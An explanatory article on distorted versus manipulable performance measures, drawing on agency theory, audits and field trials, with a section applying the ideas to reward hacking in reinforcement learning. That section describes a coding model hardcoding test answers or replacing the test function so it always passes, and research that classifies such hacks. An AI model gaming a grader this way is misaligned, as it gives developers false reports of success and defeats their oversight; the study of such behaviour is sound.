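# Remedies for distorted and for manipulable performance measures, in organisations and in reinforcement learning

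## What is the difference between a distorted measure and a manipulable one?

A performance measure is an observable score on which someone's pay or reward depends, such as a school's average test result, a division's yearly earnings or the number of cars a dealership sells. Organisations use such scores because what they want, such as an educated child or a healthy business, is hard to observe and harder to write into a contract. A measure is distorted if it is accurate but covers only part of what matters or gives the parts the wrong weights, and manipulable if the person being assessed can raise the score without doing the work. Economists have studied both faults and their remedies, mostly in firms, schools and public services. The same faults appear in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI models in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and the training procedure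 makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward without achieving what they intended.

### Principal, agent and measure

Agency theory, the economic theory of incentives, studies a principal, who sets an incentive, and an agent, who responds to it. The usual pair is an employer and an employee, but a manufacturer and its supplier fit equally well, and in the training of an AI model the developer is the principal and the model is the agent. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the field, describes the classic version. The two parties sign a contract, and the agent chooses an action that the principal cannot see. The output then depends on both that action and luck, and the contract specifies how the agent's pay depends on the output. Tying pay closely to output gives the agent a strong reason to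 work but also exposes the agent to luck. Because the agent dislikes risk, the principal has to trade incentives against insurance.

This model assumes that the principal can measure output, where "output" covers everything the principal cares about apart from the wage bill. Gibbons considers that a strong assumption which had gone largely unremarked. He drops it by splitting output into two quantities. The agent's total contribution, *y*, is what the principal benefits from, but no court could enforce a contract written on it. The performance measure, *p*, is something a contract can mention, for instance the number of units produced, with limited adjustment for quality or timely delivery. The simplest contract then pays a salary *s* plus a bonus on the measure:

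*w* = *s* + *bp*

The bonus rate *b*, also called the power of the incentive, is how much the agent's payoff rises for each extra point of score. A high *b* gives the agent a strong reason to raise *p*, but a reason to raise *y* only to the extent that the same actions raise both.

Writers on management knew of the problem before economists had a model of it. In his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", Steven Kerr gathered cases from politics, the army, medicine, orphanages, universities and factories, and traced many of them to a fascination with "objective" criteria and an overemphasis on the visible parts of a job. Gibbons admits that the classic agency model could not even represent the situation in Kerr's title. The idea is now standard, and *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a paper on the selection of managers, restates it for the allocation of resources: strong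 incentives make a manager respond more to what she privately knows, but when the measure is imperfect, they also lead her to put resources into whatever most easily improves the measured result.

### Distortion as an angle

Working out how badly a measure misdirects effort requires a model in which the agent can do more than one thing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) supplied the general framework, and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) used a model of this kind to characterise any performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Risk is the part of the score that depends on luck. Distortion is the property that matters here, and two tasks are enough to define it.

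Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the amounts of effort that the agent puts into the two tasks. Leaving luck aside, the agent's contribution and the agent's score are both weighted sums of these efforts:

*y* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂

*p* = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂

Each *f* weight is how much one more unit of a given kind of effort is worth to the principal, and the matching *g* weight is how many points that unit adds to the score. If a teacher teaches arithmetic (task 1) and essay writing (task 2), but the official test covers only arithmetic, then *f*₁ and *f*₂ are both positive while *g*₂ is zero.

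Gibbons takes the agent's cost of effort to be ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂², so each further unit of either effort costs more than the one before it. An extra unit of the first effort brings the agent *bg*₁ in bonus and costs *a*₁, so the agent increases that effort until *a*₁ = *bg*₁. By the same reasoning, *a*₂ = *bg*₂. The agent therefore divides effort between the tasks in the proportion *g*₁ to *g*₂, regardless of the *f* weights, whereas the principal would have wanted *f*₁ to *f*₂.

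Each pair of weights can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of graph paper, with the first task along the horizontal axis and the second along the vertical. Distortion is the angle θ between the value arrow **f** and the score arrow **g**. Its cosine is

cos θ = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (|**f**| |**g**|),

where the bars stand for the length of an arrow. If the two arrows point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the measure has no distortion. If they stand at right angles, the cosine is 0 and, as Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, observe, the measure has no value in an incentive system. A larger bonus makes the agent work harder in the direction of **g** without turning that direction toward **f**, which is why Baker's formula for the best bonus rate contains the angle.

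The angle is easy to confuse with a measure's scale and with its correlation with value. A score that awards ten points for every pound of value has a longer arrow than value does, but it points the same way, and the principal need only set a smaller bonus per point. A score may also be highly correlated with value and still be badly distorted, because luck may move both. Gibbons takes an example from an earlier paper by Baker, in which the measure is a division's accounting earnings and the value is the firm's stock price. The business cycle pushes both up and down, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager who is paid on them has reason to neglect the long run. A good measure induces valuable actions when people are paid on it, and a correlation in past data does not establish that it will.

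The half-square cost simplifies the algebra, but it implies that effort on one task leaves the cost of the other unchanged. As Gibbons notes, it therefore excludes the potentially important case in which the tasks compete for the agent's attention. For example, if a teacher has a fixed number of lessons in the week, a bonus on arithmetic would reduce the teaching of essays, whereas in the simple model the bonus merely fails to encourage it.

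### Manipulation

Gibbons also mentions a case in which *y* = *a*₁ and *p* = *a*₁ + *a*₂. The second action raises *p* as much as the first but adds nothing to *y*, so a contract that pays on *p* gives the agent a reason to take that action.

Manipulation is an action that has a positive weight in the score but no weight in the value. The definition goes back to a 1994 model by the accounting researchers Feltham and Xie, which Gibbs and colleagues summarise by saying that **g** includes some actions that **f** does not. The action may also do damage, and then it has a negative weight in the value. In both cases the agent spends effort on raising the score itself.

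Gibbs and colleagues distinguish a second, opportunistic kind of manipulation, in which an employee learns something after the contract is in force and uses it to raise the score instead of the firm's value. The firm can foresee ordinary manipulation when it draws up the contract, because the action is always available. Opportunistic manipulation happens only in some circumstances, so nobody knows in advance how far the measure will mislead.

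### True but partial, or false?

Outside a model, the observer has no list of weights. A simpler test is whether the reading the agent obtained was true but partial, which points to distortion, or false, which points to manipulation.

Suppose a state test covers the same few topics every year, and a teacher drills those topics and neglects the others. Her pupils' marks rise, and they correctly show that the children can do the fractions on the test, but they don't measure the geometry she skipped. A second teacher changes wrong answers to right ones on the answer sheets, which makes the marks false because they credit the children with answers they did not give. In the model, drilling has a positive weight in both value and score, though the two weights are out of proportion, while altering the sheets has a weight only in the score.

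Both kinds of behaviour occur. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, developed an algorithm to detect unexpected jumps in test scores together with suspicious answer patterns within a classroom. Using data from the Chicago public schools, they estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4–5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. Educational researchers make much the same distinction as the working test. Ferrer Esteban (2017), in *Rationale and incentives for cheating in the standardised tests*, a study of Italian schools, distinguishes "teaching to the test" and narrowing the curriculum, which are not illicit but may harm teaching, from illicit acts such as suggesting answers or "adjusting" answer sheets while checking them.

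Ferrer Esteban draws the line at legitimacy, however, which is not quite the same as truth. Gibbons quotes the case of Sears, which until 1992 paid the mechanics in its auto-repair shops out of the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they did not need. The measure was still accurate, because customers did authorise the work and Sears did earn the profit. But it left out the customers' trust and the reaction of the authorities in California, who prepared to close the business across the state. By the working test this is distortion, even though the mechanics committed fraud, because counting the profits more carefully would not have helped.

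The test also requires someone to decide beforehand what the measure is supposed to show. At H.J. Heinz, another of Gibbons's cases, division managers received a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, and they produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services in advance. The figures may have been an accurate record of what left the warehouse before the year's end, but they gave a false picture of how much the division's business had grown, which is presumably what head office wanted to know.

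Memorised answers raise the same difficulty in the classroom. One practice that Jacob and Levitt investigated, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, was teaching pupils the answers to specific test questions. Those pupils write the correct answers themselves, so their marks accurately show how they did on those questions, but hardly anyone wants to know only that. A mark is supposed to measure some command of the subject the questions represent, and a child who has learned a list of answers may have none. A good deal of ordinary test preparation falls between this and honest teaching. A World Bank presentation on the inflation of test scores lists "coaching", meaning practice on a test's presentation, marking rubrics and incidental content, separately from cheating and the reallocation of teaching time.

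### The same test applied to code

When a model learns to program by reinforcement learning, a grader, the program that turns an attempt into a reward, runs the model's code against some tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a given year is a leap year, and there are two sample tests, 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). The model submits a function that checks whether the year is divisible by four. It passes both tests but wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year. The grader reported a true result about two years, which are too few to establish that the function is correct. Now suppose that the model's code replaces the test function with one that always returns a pass. The grader again reports success, but the report is false because nothing has compared the function's output with the right answer. The divisibility rule corresponds to the drilled topics and the replaced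 test to the altered answer sheet.

A model can also put memorised answers into code, for example by writing a function that recognises the inputs 2023 and 2024 and returns the stored answer for each. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, each agent works in a folder that contains the visible test cases and the script that runs them, so it can hardcode the expected answers or, more crudely, edit the testing files. Researchers tend to count both as hacks but classify them separately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) does so in its instructions to a language model that labels code edits. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) has a separate category for code that merely returns the answer to a worked example in the problem statement. That study also counts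 an edit to the tests as reward hacking even when the submitted solution is correct, since the pass is then accurate by luck and not because of the edit.

### How other writers use the words

Writers use these terms differently. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) uses "gaming" for at least three kinds of response: moving effort from valuable but hard-to-measure activities to measured ones, exploiting classification rules to make performance look better than it is, and timing decisions to catch temporarily high rewards. The working test would class the first as distortion and the second as manipulation, and the third could be either. Readers who meet "gaming" in this literature therefore have to look at what the agents did to tell which fault is meant. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the case of a teacher caught passing test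 answers to pupils as distortion, though it is manipulation under the definitions above. Gibbs and colleagues treat the two as separate properties of a measure. They asked managers in car dealerships two questions about distortion (whether a measure encouraged a short-term emphasis and whether it encouraged cooperation) and another about how far it motivated manipulation.

### A numerical example

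In a simple example of both faults, an agent has two real tasks, worth 4 and 3 to the principal per unit of effort. The agent earns 5 points per unit of effort on the first task and none on the second. A third action, falsification, also earns 5 points per unit of effort but is worth nothing to the principal. Each action costs the agent half the square of the effort put into it, measured in the same money as the value to the principal.

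| Action | Value per unit | Points per unit | Cost of *a* units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 4 | 5 | ½*a*² |
| Second task | 3 | 0 | ½*a*² |
| Falsification | 0 | 5 | ½*a*² |

If the principal could choose the efforts directly, it would increase each one until the next unit cost as much as it was worth. That gives 4 units of the first task, 3 of the second and no falsification. The value is 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25 and the cost is 8 + 4.5 = 12.5, so the surplus, value less cost, is 12.5, the highest that any combination of efforts can yield.

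Suppose first that falsification is impossible. The value arrow is (4, 3) and the score arrow is (5, 0). Both have length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 20/25, or 0.8, and the angle is about 37 degrees. At a bonus of 1 per point, the agent puts 5 units into the first task and none into the second, which earns an accurate score of 25.

Once falsification becomes possible, the agent does 5 units of it as well, because it earns the same points at the same cost as the first task. The score doubles to 50, but the value stays at 20. Twenty-five of the points are now false, and producing them costs the agent 12.5. The principal sees only the score, so it cannot distinguish this agent from one who put 10 honest units into the first task and also scored 50.

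## What corrects a distorted measure?

Suppose again that the agent in the example cannot falsify anything, so the score's only flaw is that it leaves out the second task. The principal can pay less for each point, add a score for the second task, or ask someone to judge the agent's work as a whole.

### Weaker incentives

At a bonus rate of *b*, the agent supplies *bg*₁ units of effort on the first task and *bg*₂ on the second. Putting these efforts into the formulas for value and cost gives the surplus that the contract produces:

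*S*(*b*) = *b*(*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) − ½*b*²(*g*₁² + *g*₂²)

The value grows in proportion to *b* but the cost grows with its square, so beyond some point a higher rate costs more than it brings in. The surplus is highest at

*b*\* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²) = (|**f**| / |**g**|) cos θ.

Gibbons calls the two factors in the last expression scaling and alignment. Scaling adjusts for the units of the score. Alignment lowers the best rate as the angle between the score arrow and the value arrow grows, reaching zero at a right angle. In the classic agency model, the principal weakens the incentive because a stronger one would expose the agent to more risk. Here the agent does not mind risk, and the principal weakens the incentive because part of the effort it induces produces too little value to justify it.

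In the example both arrows have length 5, so the scaling factor is 1 and the best rate equals the cosine, 0.8. At a rate of 1, the agent does 5 units of the first task, which are worth 20 and cost 12.5, leaving a surplus of 7.5. At 0.8, the agent does 4 units, which are worth 16 and cost 8, so the surplus rises to 8. The best efforts would yield a surplus of 12.5. The lower rate corrects the overwork on the first task but leaves the second undone, which accounts for the remaining loss of 4.5.

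At the optimal rate *b*\*, the surplus is ½|**f**|² cos²θ, while the best efforts yield ½|**f**|². A single measure can therefore attain at most a share cos²θ of the best surplus. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) derives this share and uses it as an index of how well a measure fits the principal's objective. The share is 0.64 in the example, and would be 0.5 at an angle of 45 degrees and 0.25 at 60 degrees.

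The index assumes that the tasks are independent and equally costly. Budde also works through a case in which only the first task has value but the score counts both equally, so the angle is 45 degrees and, according to the index, the score should attain half of the best surplus. He then supposes that work on either task makes the other easier. The principal would now want some of the second task done because it helps with the first, and the same score attains three quarters of the best surplus. The share attained depends on how close the agent's efforts come to those the principal would have chosen, which depends on the costs as well as the weights.

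These calculations add up both parties' gains, assuming that the principal can recover the agent's gain through the salary. At a rate of 0.8, the agent earns a bonus of 16 for efforts that cost 8, so the principal would have to charge the agent for the job by setting a salary of −8. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) rules out such charges, which halves the principal's best rate. In the example, that rate is 0.4 and leaves the principal a profit of 4. A low bonus rate therefore does not prove that a principal is worried about distortion.

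### When the best bonus is none

So far, the bonus on the first task has only failed to encourage the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider tasks that compete for the agent's attention. Their example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

The model makes three assumptions about this job. The builder's cost depends only on the total attention he gives it. He takes some satisfaction in his work, so he will do a certain amount without a bonus and is willing to divide his attention as the owner asks. Without the part of the job that the owner cannot measure, the work has no value, however punctual it is.

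Under these assumptions, the best linear contract is a fixed wage. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, even a tiny one, an hour spent on finishing early pays the builder more than an hour spent on care and takes the same effort. He then puts all his attention into finishing early, and the job is worth nothing. A penalty for punctuality is no better, because he would ignore the deadline and do less work in total. With a fixed wage, he does as much work as he is happy to do and divides it sensibly between speed and care. This result holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk and the owner can measure punctuality exactly.

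The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The builder abandons the unmeasured task because the two kinds of attention are perfect substitutes in his costs. If they were imperfect substitutes, a small bonus would draw only some of his attention away from that task, and the best bonus rate might be low but above zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the opposite conclusion for tasks that help each other. If teaching basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, a school that can test only basic skills should pay more for them than if the two were unrelated. A fixed wage also works poorly for an agent who does nothing without a bonus.

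The field evidence for weaker incentives consists mostly of patterns in existing contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronic components industry, where some firms employ their own salespeople and others use independent representatives. The best predictor of whether a firm employed its own was how difficult it was perceived to be to measure an individual's sales. In fast-food chains, franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. According to the theory, a franchisee can safely have a strong incentive to sell because the franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-run value, whereas a salaried manager with the same incentive might let the restaurant run down.

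The theory predicts these patterns, but they do not show that any firm gained by weakening an incentive, since firms that choose different contracts may differ in other ways. There is better evidence that strong incentives work where a measure covers nearly the whole job. Gibbons mentions a firm that installs car windshields, which moved its workers from salaries to piece rates. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because of the kind of worker the new scheme attracted.

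An employer can sometimes keep a strong incentive on the measured task by changing the job or the person who does it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the most easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, with stronger incentives for the first. An employer can also forbid competing activities instead of offering stronger incentives to outweigh them. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) argues for appointing a manager who personally favours the badly measured activity, such as improving a company's effect on society. Such a manager would otherwise give profit too little attention, so the company can tie his pay strongly to profit without making him neglect the other activity.

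### Additional measures

In the example, adding a second score that gives 5 points for each unit of the second task removes the distortion completely. The principal pays 0.8 per point on the first score and 0.6 per point on the second. The agent then does 0.8 × 5 = 4 units of the first task and 0.6 × 5 = 3 of the second, as the principal would have chosen, and the surplus is 12.5.

An agent with several scores responds to the sum of the score arrows, each multiplied by its bonus rate. Here the sum is 0.8 × (5, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 5) = (4, 3), which is the value arrow. Distortion disappears whenever some choice of rates makes the sum point the same way as the value arrow. Feltham and Xie's 1994 model is the general treatment of several measures. Thiele cites his own result that a principal with enough suitable measures can induce undistorted effort.

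A measure can be suitable without being good on its own. If the second score gave 5 points for a unit of either task, rates of 0.2 on the first score and 0.6 on the second would work just as well. A second score that weights the tasks in the same proportions as the first doesn't help, however accurate it is. For example, another arithmetic test won't correct a school's neglect of essays. Two scores that weight the tasks in different proportions are enough for two tasks, but a job with twenty tasks may need as many as twenty scores.

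Some combinations require a negative rate. If the second score gave 10 points per unit of the first task and 5 per unit of the second, the principal would have to pay 0.6 per point on the second score and deduct 0.4 per point on the first. An agent who could lower the first score at no cost would do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom raise the same possibility for negative rates in their model. A combination may therefore be algebraically perfect but unusable in practice.

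Luck is a further cost. A risk-averse agent whose pay depends on an erratic score wants compensation for the risk, and the amount grows with the square of the bonus rate. Let *n* be the agent's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the luck in the score. In Budde's account of the model, the best rate on a single score falls to

*b*\* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂² + *n*),

and the surplus falls in the same proportion. Suppose that the first score in the example is free of luck but the second has *n* = 25. The best rate on the second score is then 15/50, or 0.3, instead of 0.6. The agent does 1.5 units of the second task, which adds 2.25 to the surplus after allowing for the risk, where a precise score would have added 4.5. The total is 10.25, which is better than the 8 available without a second score but short of 12.5.

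Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if two tasks compete for attention, the harder it is to measure one, the less the principal should pay for results in the other, even if the measure of those results is excellent. A noisy essay test would be a reason to pay less for results in arithmetic.

Thiele compares a principal who invests directly in extra measures with one who hires a supervisor to gather them. The principal cannot contract on the supervisor's effort either, so hiring one creates a second incentive problem. Thiele finds delegation worthwhile if the supervisor's evaluations are precise enough and the principal's free measures are badly enough aligned.

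Thiele also cites the University of Rochester's business school, which adjusted its evaluation and reward system in the early 1990s to improve teaching. The old system had favoured research. The quality of teaching rose significantly, and research output fell. The professors evidently responded to the change, and the fall in research suggests that the two tasks competed for their time, a possibility that the simple cost function in the example excludes. Whether the school gained depends on how it valued the lost research. If the old system had drawn too much effort into research, the change was supposed to cause some decline.

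### A supervisor's judgement

Colleagues can easily recognise some contributions that are very hard to score. Lincoln Electric, an American welding equipment maker well known for its piece rates, also pays a bonus based on management's judgement of each worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability. In a typical year, this bonus makes up half of a worker's pay. Although banks can calculate a currency trader's profits every evening, Gibbons reports that part of a trader's bonus at Citicorp depended on how well the bank's salespeople thought the trader had carried out clients' orders.

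Subjective evaluation can correct distortion. The evaluator judges overall performance after the fact, without a fixed formula, and so can consider whatever the score omits. But a court cannot check such a judgement, so an employer who has promised a bonus for good work can declare the work poor and keep the money.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, set out a model in which the employer keeps the promise because of what it would lose by breaking it. In each period the worker's contribution is either 1 or 0, and more effort makes a 1 more likely. The firm and the worker both see the result but could not prove it in court. The firm promises a bonus *B* for a contribution of 1, and if it ever fails to pay, the worker refuses to work for it again. Let *V*(*B*) be the firm's expected profit per period while the promise holds,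 and *r* its discount rate. A profit of *V*(*B*) in every later period is worth *V*(*B*)/*r* today, so the firm pays only if this is at least as much as the bonus it could save:

*V*(*B*) ≥ *rB*

In the worked example, the ideal bonus is 1. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the firm can credibly promise that bonus, because breaking the promise would save it the equivalent of 0.05 per period but lose it about 0.063 per period in profit. At 7 percent the largest credible bonus is about 0.89, and at 10 percent the firm cannot credibly promise any bonus, because it places too little value on future profit. Higher wages elsewhere also make the promise less credible, because the firm has to offer a higher salary and so has less profit to lose.

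Baker and colleagues then add an objective score that the firm can use in an enforceable contract. On some days hard work raises the worker's contribution but not the score, and on others a little effort raises the score but not the contribution. The worker knows which kind of day it is before choosing how hard to work. The variance *v* of the effect of effort on the score measures the distortion. If the firm uses the score alone, the best bonus is 1/(1 + *v*), by the same reasoning as before but with days in place of tasks.

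A better score can make the firm's promise of a discretionary bonus more credible or less. It makes the relationship more profitable, which gives the firm more to lose by breaking its promise. But it also improves the firm's fallback, because a worker who has stopped trusting the firm may still accept a contract on the score that a court will enforce. In an example with a discount rate of 8 percent, the fallback is so attractive when *v* is below about 0.92 that the firm cannot credibly promise any discretionary bonus. As *v* rises beyond that, the discretionary bonus grows and the bonus on the score shrinks. Once *v* passes about 3.17, a contract on the score alone would lose money, so the firm has no fallback and a better score makes a larger discretionary bonus credible. The abstract of the published version, *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), mentions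 circumstances in which neither kind of contract is profitable alone but a suitable combination is.

A supervisor can also use judgement to decide afterwards how much the score itself should count. Baker and colleagues analyse this arrangement too. It has the same weakness, because a firm that has promised to give a high score its full weight may later prefer not to.

Judgement helps only if the judge knows something that the measures miss. Gibbons cites a study of chief executives' pay by Hayes and Schaefer, which suggests that boards of directors have such knowledge. The study found that differences in salary and bonus not explained by current stock returns, sales and earnings predicted how firms would later perform on those measures.

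### Leniency and favouritism

The firm in this model is tempted to rate too harshly because it saves the bonus. A supervisor who hands out someone else's money may instead be tempted to rate everybody well to avoid quarrels. Leniency weakens the incentive, because if good and mediocre work receive nearly the same rating, the agent gains little by doing good work, however large the bonus. Favouritism misdirects effort. If a supervisor rewards friends and flatterers, the firm has replaced a distorted measure with a manipulable one, because employees can raise their ratings by cultivating the supervisor, which adds nothing to the firm's value.

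An employer can prevent leniency by fixing in advance how many people may receive each rating. If this also fixes total pay, the employer no longer saves money by rating good work as bad. But a fixed distribution does not protect against favouritism, because someone still has to decide who gets the highest ratings.

### A trial in Pakistani schools

Few experiments have studied subjective evaluation. Manthei and Sliwka (2019), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, ran a field experiment in a bank. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, believe that theirs is the first study in any sector to isolate the effect of subjective incentives compared with objective ones. They randomly assigned each of about 230 schools in a large private system in Pakistan to one of three contracts for 2018.

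In the control schools, every core-subject teacher received a 5 percent raise. In the other schools, the raise depended on the teacher's rank within the school: 10 percent for the top tenth, 7 percent for the next three tenths, 5 percent for most of the rest, and 2 percent or nothing for those at the bottom. In one group of these schools, the manager, usually the principal or vice-principal, ranked teachers on four to ten criteria that the teachers knew in advance, such as managing pupils' behaviour better or helping to plan an after-school event. In the other group, the ranking depended on pupils' progress in tests, relative to pupils across the system who had started at the same level. At the school system's request, four times as many schools used the managers' rankings as used either of the other contracts.

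Pay based on managers' judgement raised test scores by 0.086 standard deviations compared with the flat raise, and test-based pay raised them by 0.092, a difference well within the margin of error. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gains, because they were at least as large on material from earlier grades and on questions from international tests, for which teachers would not have prepared their pupils. Managers therefore obtained the same academic improvement without tying pay directly to the tests.

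The two contracts differed in some effects outside the tests. On an index of socio-emotional development, pupils in the schools that used judgement scored 0.05 standard deviations higher than those in the schools that used test scores. The two groups differed mainly in love of learning and in whether pupils liked their school or wanted to leave it. They did not differ significantly in ethical behaviour, global citizenship or inquisitiveness. Andrabi and Brown also filmed 6,800 hours of lessons. Test preparation took up 0.76 minutes of a 20-minute observation under test-based pay, compared with 0.14 minutes in the control schools. Teachers under test-based pay also used harsher discipline, such as yelling at pupils.

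These results agree with the theory of distortion, but the effects outside the tests are modest. The difference on the index is significant only at the 10 percent level, and neither group differed significantly from the control schools. Test preparation increased fivefold but still took less than a minute. The trial also does not support a fixed wage in these schools, because pupils whose teachers received the flat raise learned less and were not measurably better off in other respects.

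Andrabi and Brown found no evidence of favouritism or gender bias in the managers' ratings, and teachers considered the ratings a less noisy measure of their effort than test results. But the results depended on the manager. For the weakest fifth of managers, the researchers could not rule out that subjective pay had no effect. Managers had also set goals before anyone knew which contract their school would have. Where those goals put more weight on test scores, subjective pay raised the scores but harmed socio-emotional development. Subjective pay can therefore reproduce the distortion when the manager cares mainly about test scores.

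The schools were unusual in ways that probably helped. They charged fees of $2,300 to $4,300 a year, adjusted for purchasing power, and their managers made nearly twice as many classroom observations as American principals. The fixed schedule of raises also prevented managers from rating everyone highly, and gave the school system little to gain by withholding rewards teachers had earned. The trial is therefore good evidence that capable managers can see what a test doesn't measure, but it hardly addresses the problem in Baker and colleagues' model, which is whether an employer who is free to withhold a bonus will pay it.

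## What protects a measure from manipulation?

When the agent in the example could not falsify, the best bonus the principal could offer was 0.8 per point. When the agent can falsify, the same bonus produces no surplus. The agent still does 4 units of the first task, which yield the surplus of 8. But falsification also earns 4 per unit, so the agent does 4 units of that too, and the effort costs 8, which reduces the surplus to 0. The total bonus payment doubles to 32, but this only moves money from the principal to the agent and doesn't change the surplus.

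A lower rate would reduce the real work along with the falsification, whereas a score that nobody could falsify would restore the full surplus of 8 at the existing rate. The second task would still not be done, because protecting a score does not change what it covers. The principal can get closer to that surplus by catching and punishing falsification or by making it harder.

### Detection and penalty

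An audit is a more reliable but more expensive check that the principal applies to some cases after reading the ordinary measure. The economic theory of audits goes back to Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, in which one party privately sees how well a venture has done and the other can learn the truth only by paying for an investigation. A lender in this position investigates only borrowers who say they cannot repay in full, because a borrower gains nothing by making any other false report. An employer who pays for high scores would audit high scores for the same reason.

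Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment explains how an audit deters. Someone considering an offence compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the loss that follows. Let *q* be the probability that the principal detects falsification, and *L* the agent's total loss on detection for each falsified unit, including any bonus repaid. At a bonus rate of 0.8, the return on a further unit of falsification is

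4 − *qL*.

The agent falsifies until the cost of another unit equals its expected net gain, 4 − *qL*. Under the half-square cost, it therefore falsifies exactly 4 − *qL* units, and none once *qL* reaches 4. The following results assume a 10 percent chance of detection.

| Total loss per falsified unit, if detected | Expected return per unit | Units falsified | Surplus before the cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
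| 4 (the agent repays the gain) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If an agent is caught falsifying a measure one time in ten, taking back the gain does little to deter it, because the agent still keeps the money the other nine times. The incentive disappears only if the agent loses at least ten times the gain when caught.

This calculation also explains why a principal would audit at random. Suppose an audit costs 10 and always detects falsification. Auditing every score would cost more than the 8 it saves. But if the principal can impose a loss of 40 per unit, auditing one score in ten is enough, and the average cost of 1 leaves a surplus of 7. In the simplest version of Townsend's model, the principal either always investigates a given report or never does. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits are generally better. If the penalty is larger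 than the gain from lying, auditing every time deters more than it needs to, and the principal can save money by auditing less often. The selection must also be unpredictable, since an agent who knows that the principal checks every tenth score can safely falsify the other nine.

### Limits on the penalty

The principal can't make audits as rare as it likes, because rarer audits require larger penalties and penalties have a practical limit. An agent who falsified 4 units at a penalty of 40 each would owe 160, five times the entire bonus. Few employees could pay a fine that large, and courts would rarely enforce it.

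Suppose instead that the principal can at most withhold the whole bonus, including the part the agent earned honestly. An agent who falsifies then keeps the bonus with probability 1 − *q*. It does 4(1 − *q*) units each of the first task and falsification, for an expected net gain of 16(1 − *q*)². At a detection rate of 10 percent, that gain is 12.96, compared with 8 for an honest agent. Honesty becomes the better choice only when detection reaches about 29 percent, so the principal has to audit nearly three times as often as with the larger penalty. If the principal can recover only the false part of the bonus, the agent still gains from some falsification unless detection is certain.

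An employer can raise the limit by giving the agent more to lose. In 1974 Becker and George Stigler argued that high pay makes agents less corrupt if someone supervises them, because they fear losing a job that pays more than they could earn elsewhere. High pay does not deter corruption without supervision. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

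The formula also assumes that the auditor is honest. An auditor may accept a bribe, and more auditing may then simply transfer money from one official to another, as Olken (2007) points out in *Monitoring Corruption*. The detection probability *q* is therefore the chance that an audit takes place, finds proof, and leads to a truthful report that somebody acts on. If any of these steps is unlikely, frequent audits will deter very little.

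### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken ran a randomised trial in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme funded the projects, and a typical grant of about $8,800 was larger than a village's usual annual budget. The villagers who ran the project received the grant in three instalments and had to account for their spending at a public meeting before getting the next one. They could falsify these accounts by billing for more rock than they had bought, or by claiming wages for neighbours who had worked unpaid.

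A project normally had about a 4 percent chance of an audit by the central government. In randomly chosen subdistricts, containing 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction started that an audit was certain. To estimate how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes at random points in each finished road and estimate the quantity of materials. Other surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to measure how much material normally disappears without theft. The villages heard nothing about this survey until the surveyors arrived, so they could not prepare for it.

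Where the chance of an audit was 4 percent, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent where an audit was certain. This difference is only marginally significant, and it shrinks to 4.8 percentage points in one of the three statistical specifications. When culverts, retaining walls and similar works are included, the reduction is about 9 points in all three specifications and clearly significant. The levels are less certain than the differences because they depend on assumptions about normal losses.

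The threat of an audit seems to have produced the reduction, since villages that had a first audit during construction did not differ significantly in their results from villages still waiting for one. Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing, perhaps because the probability of a formal penalty, as used in the formula, was still close to zero. The auditors recorded a problem in 90 percent of the villages, but the problems were mostly procedural, such as a missing receipt or a tender submitted orally, and few if any cases contained enough evidence for a prosecution.

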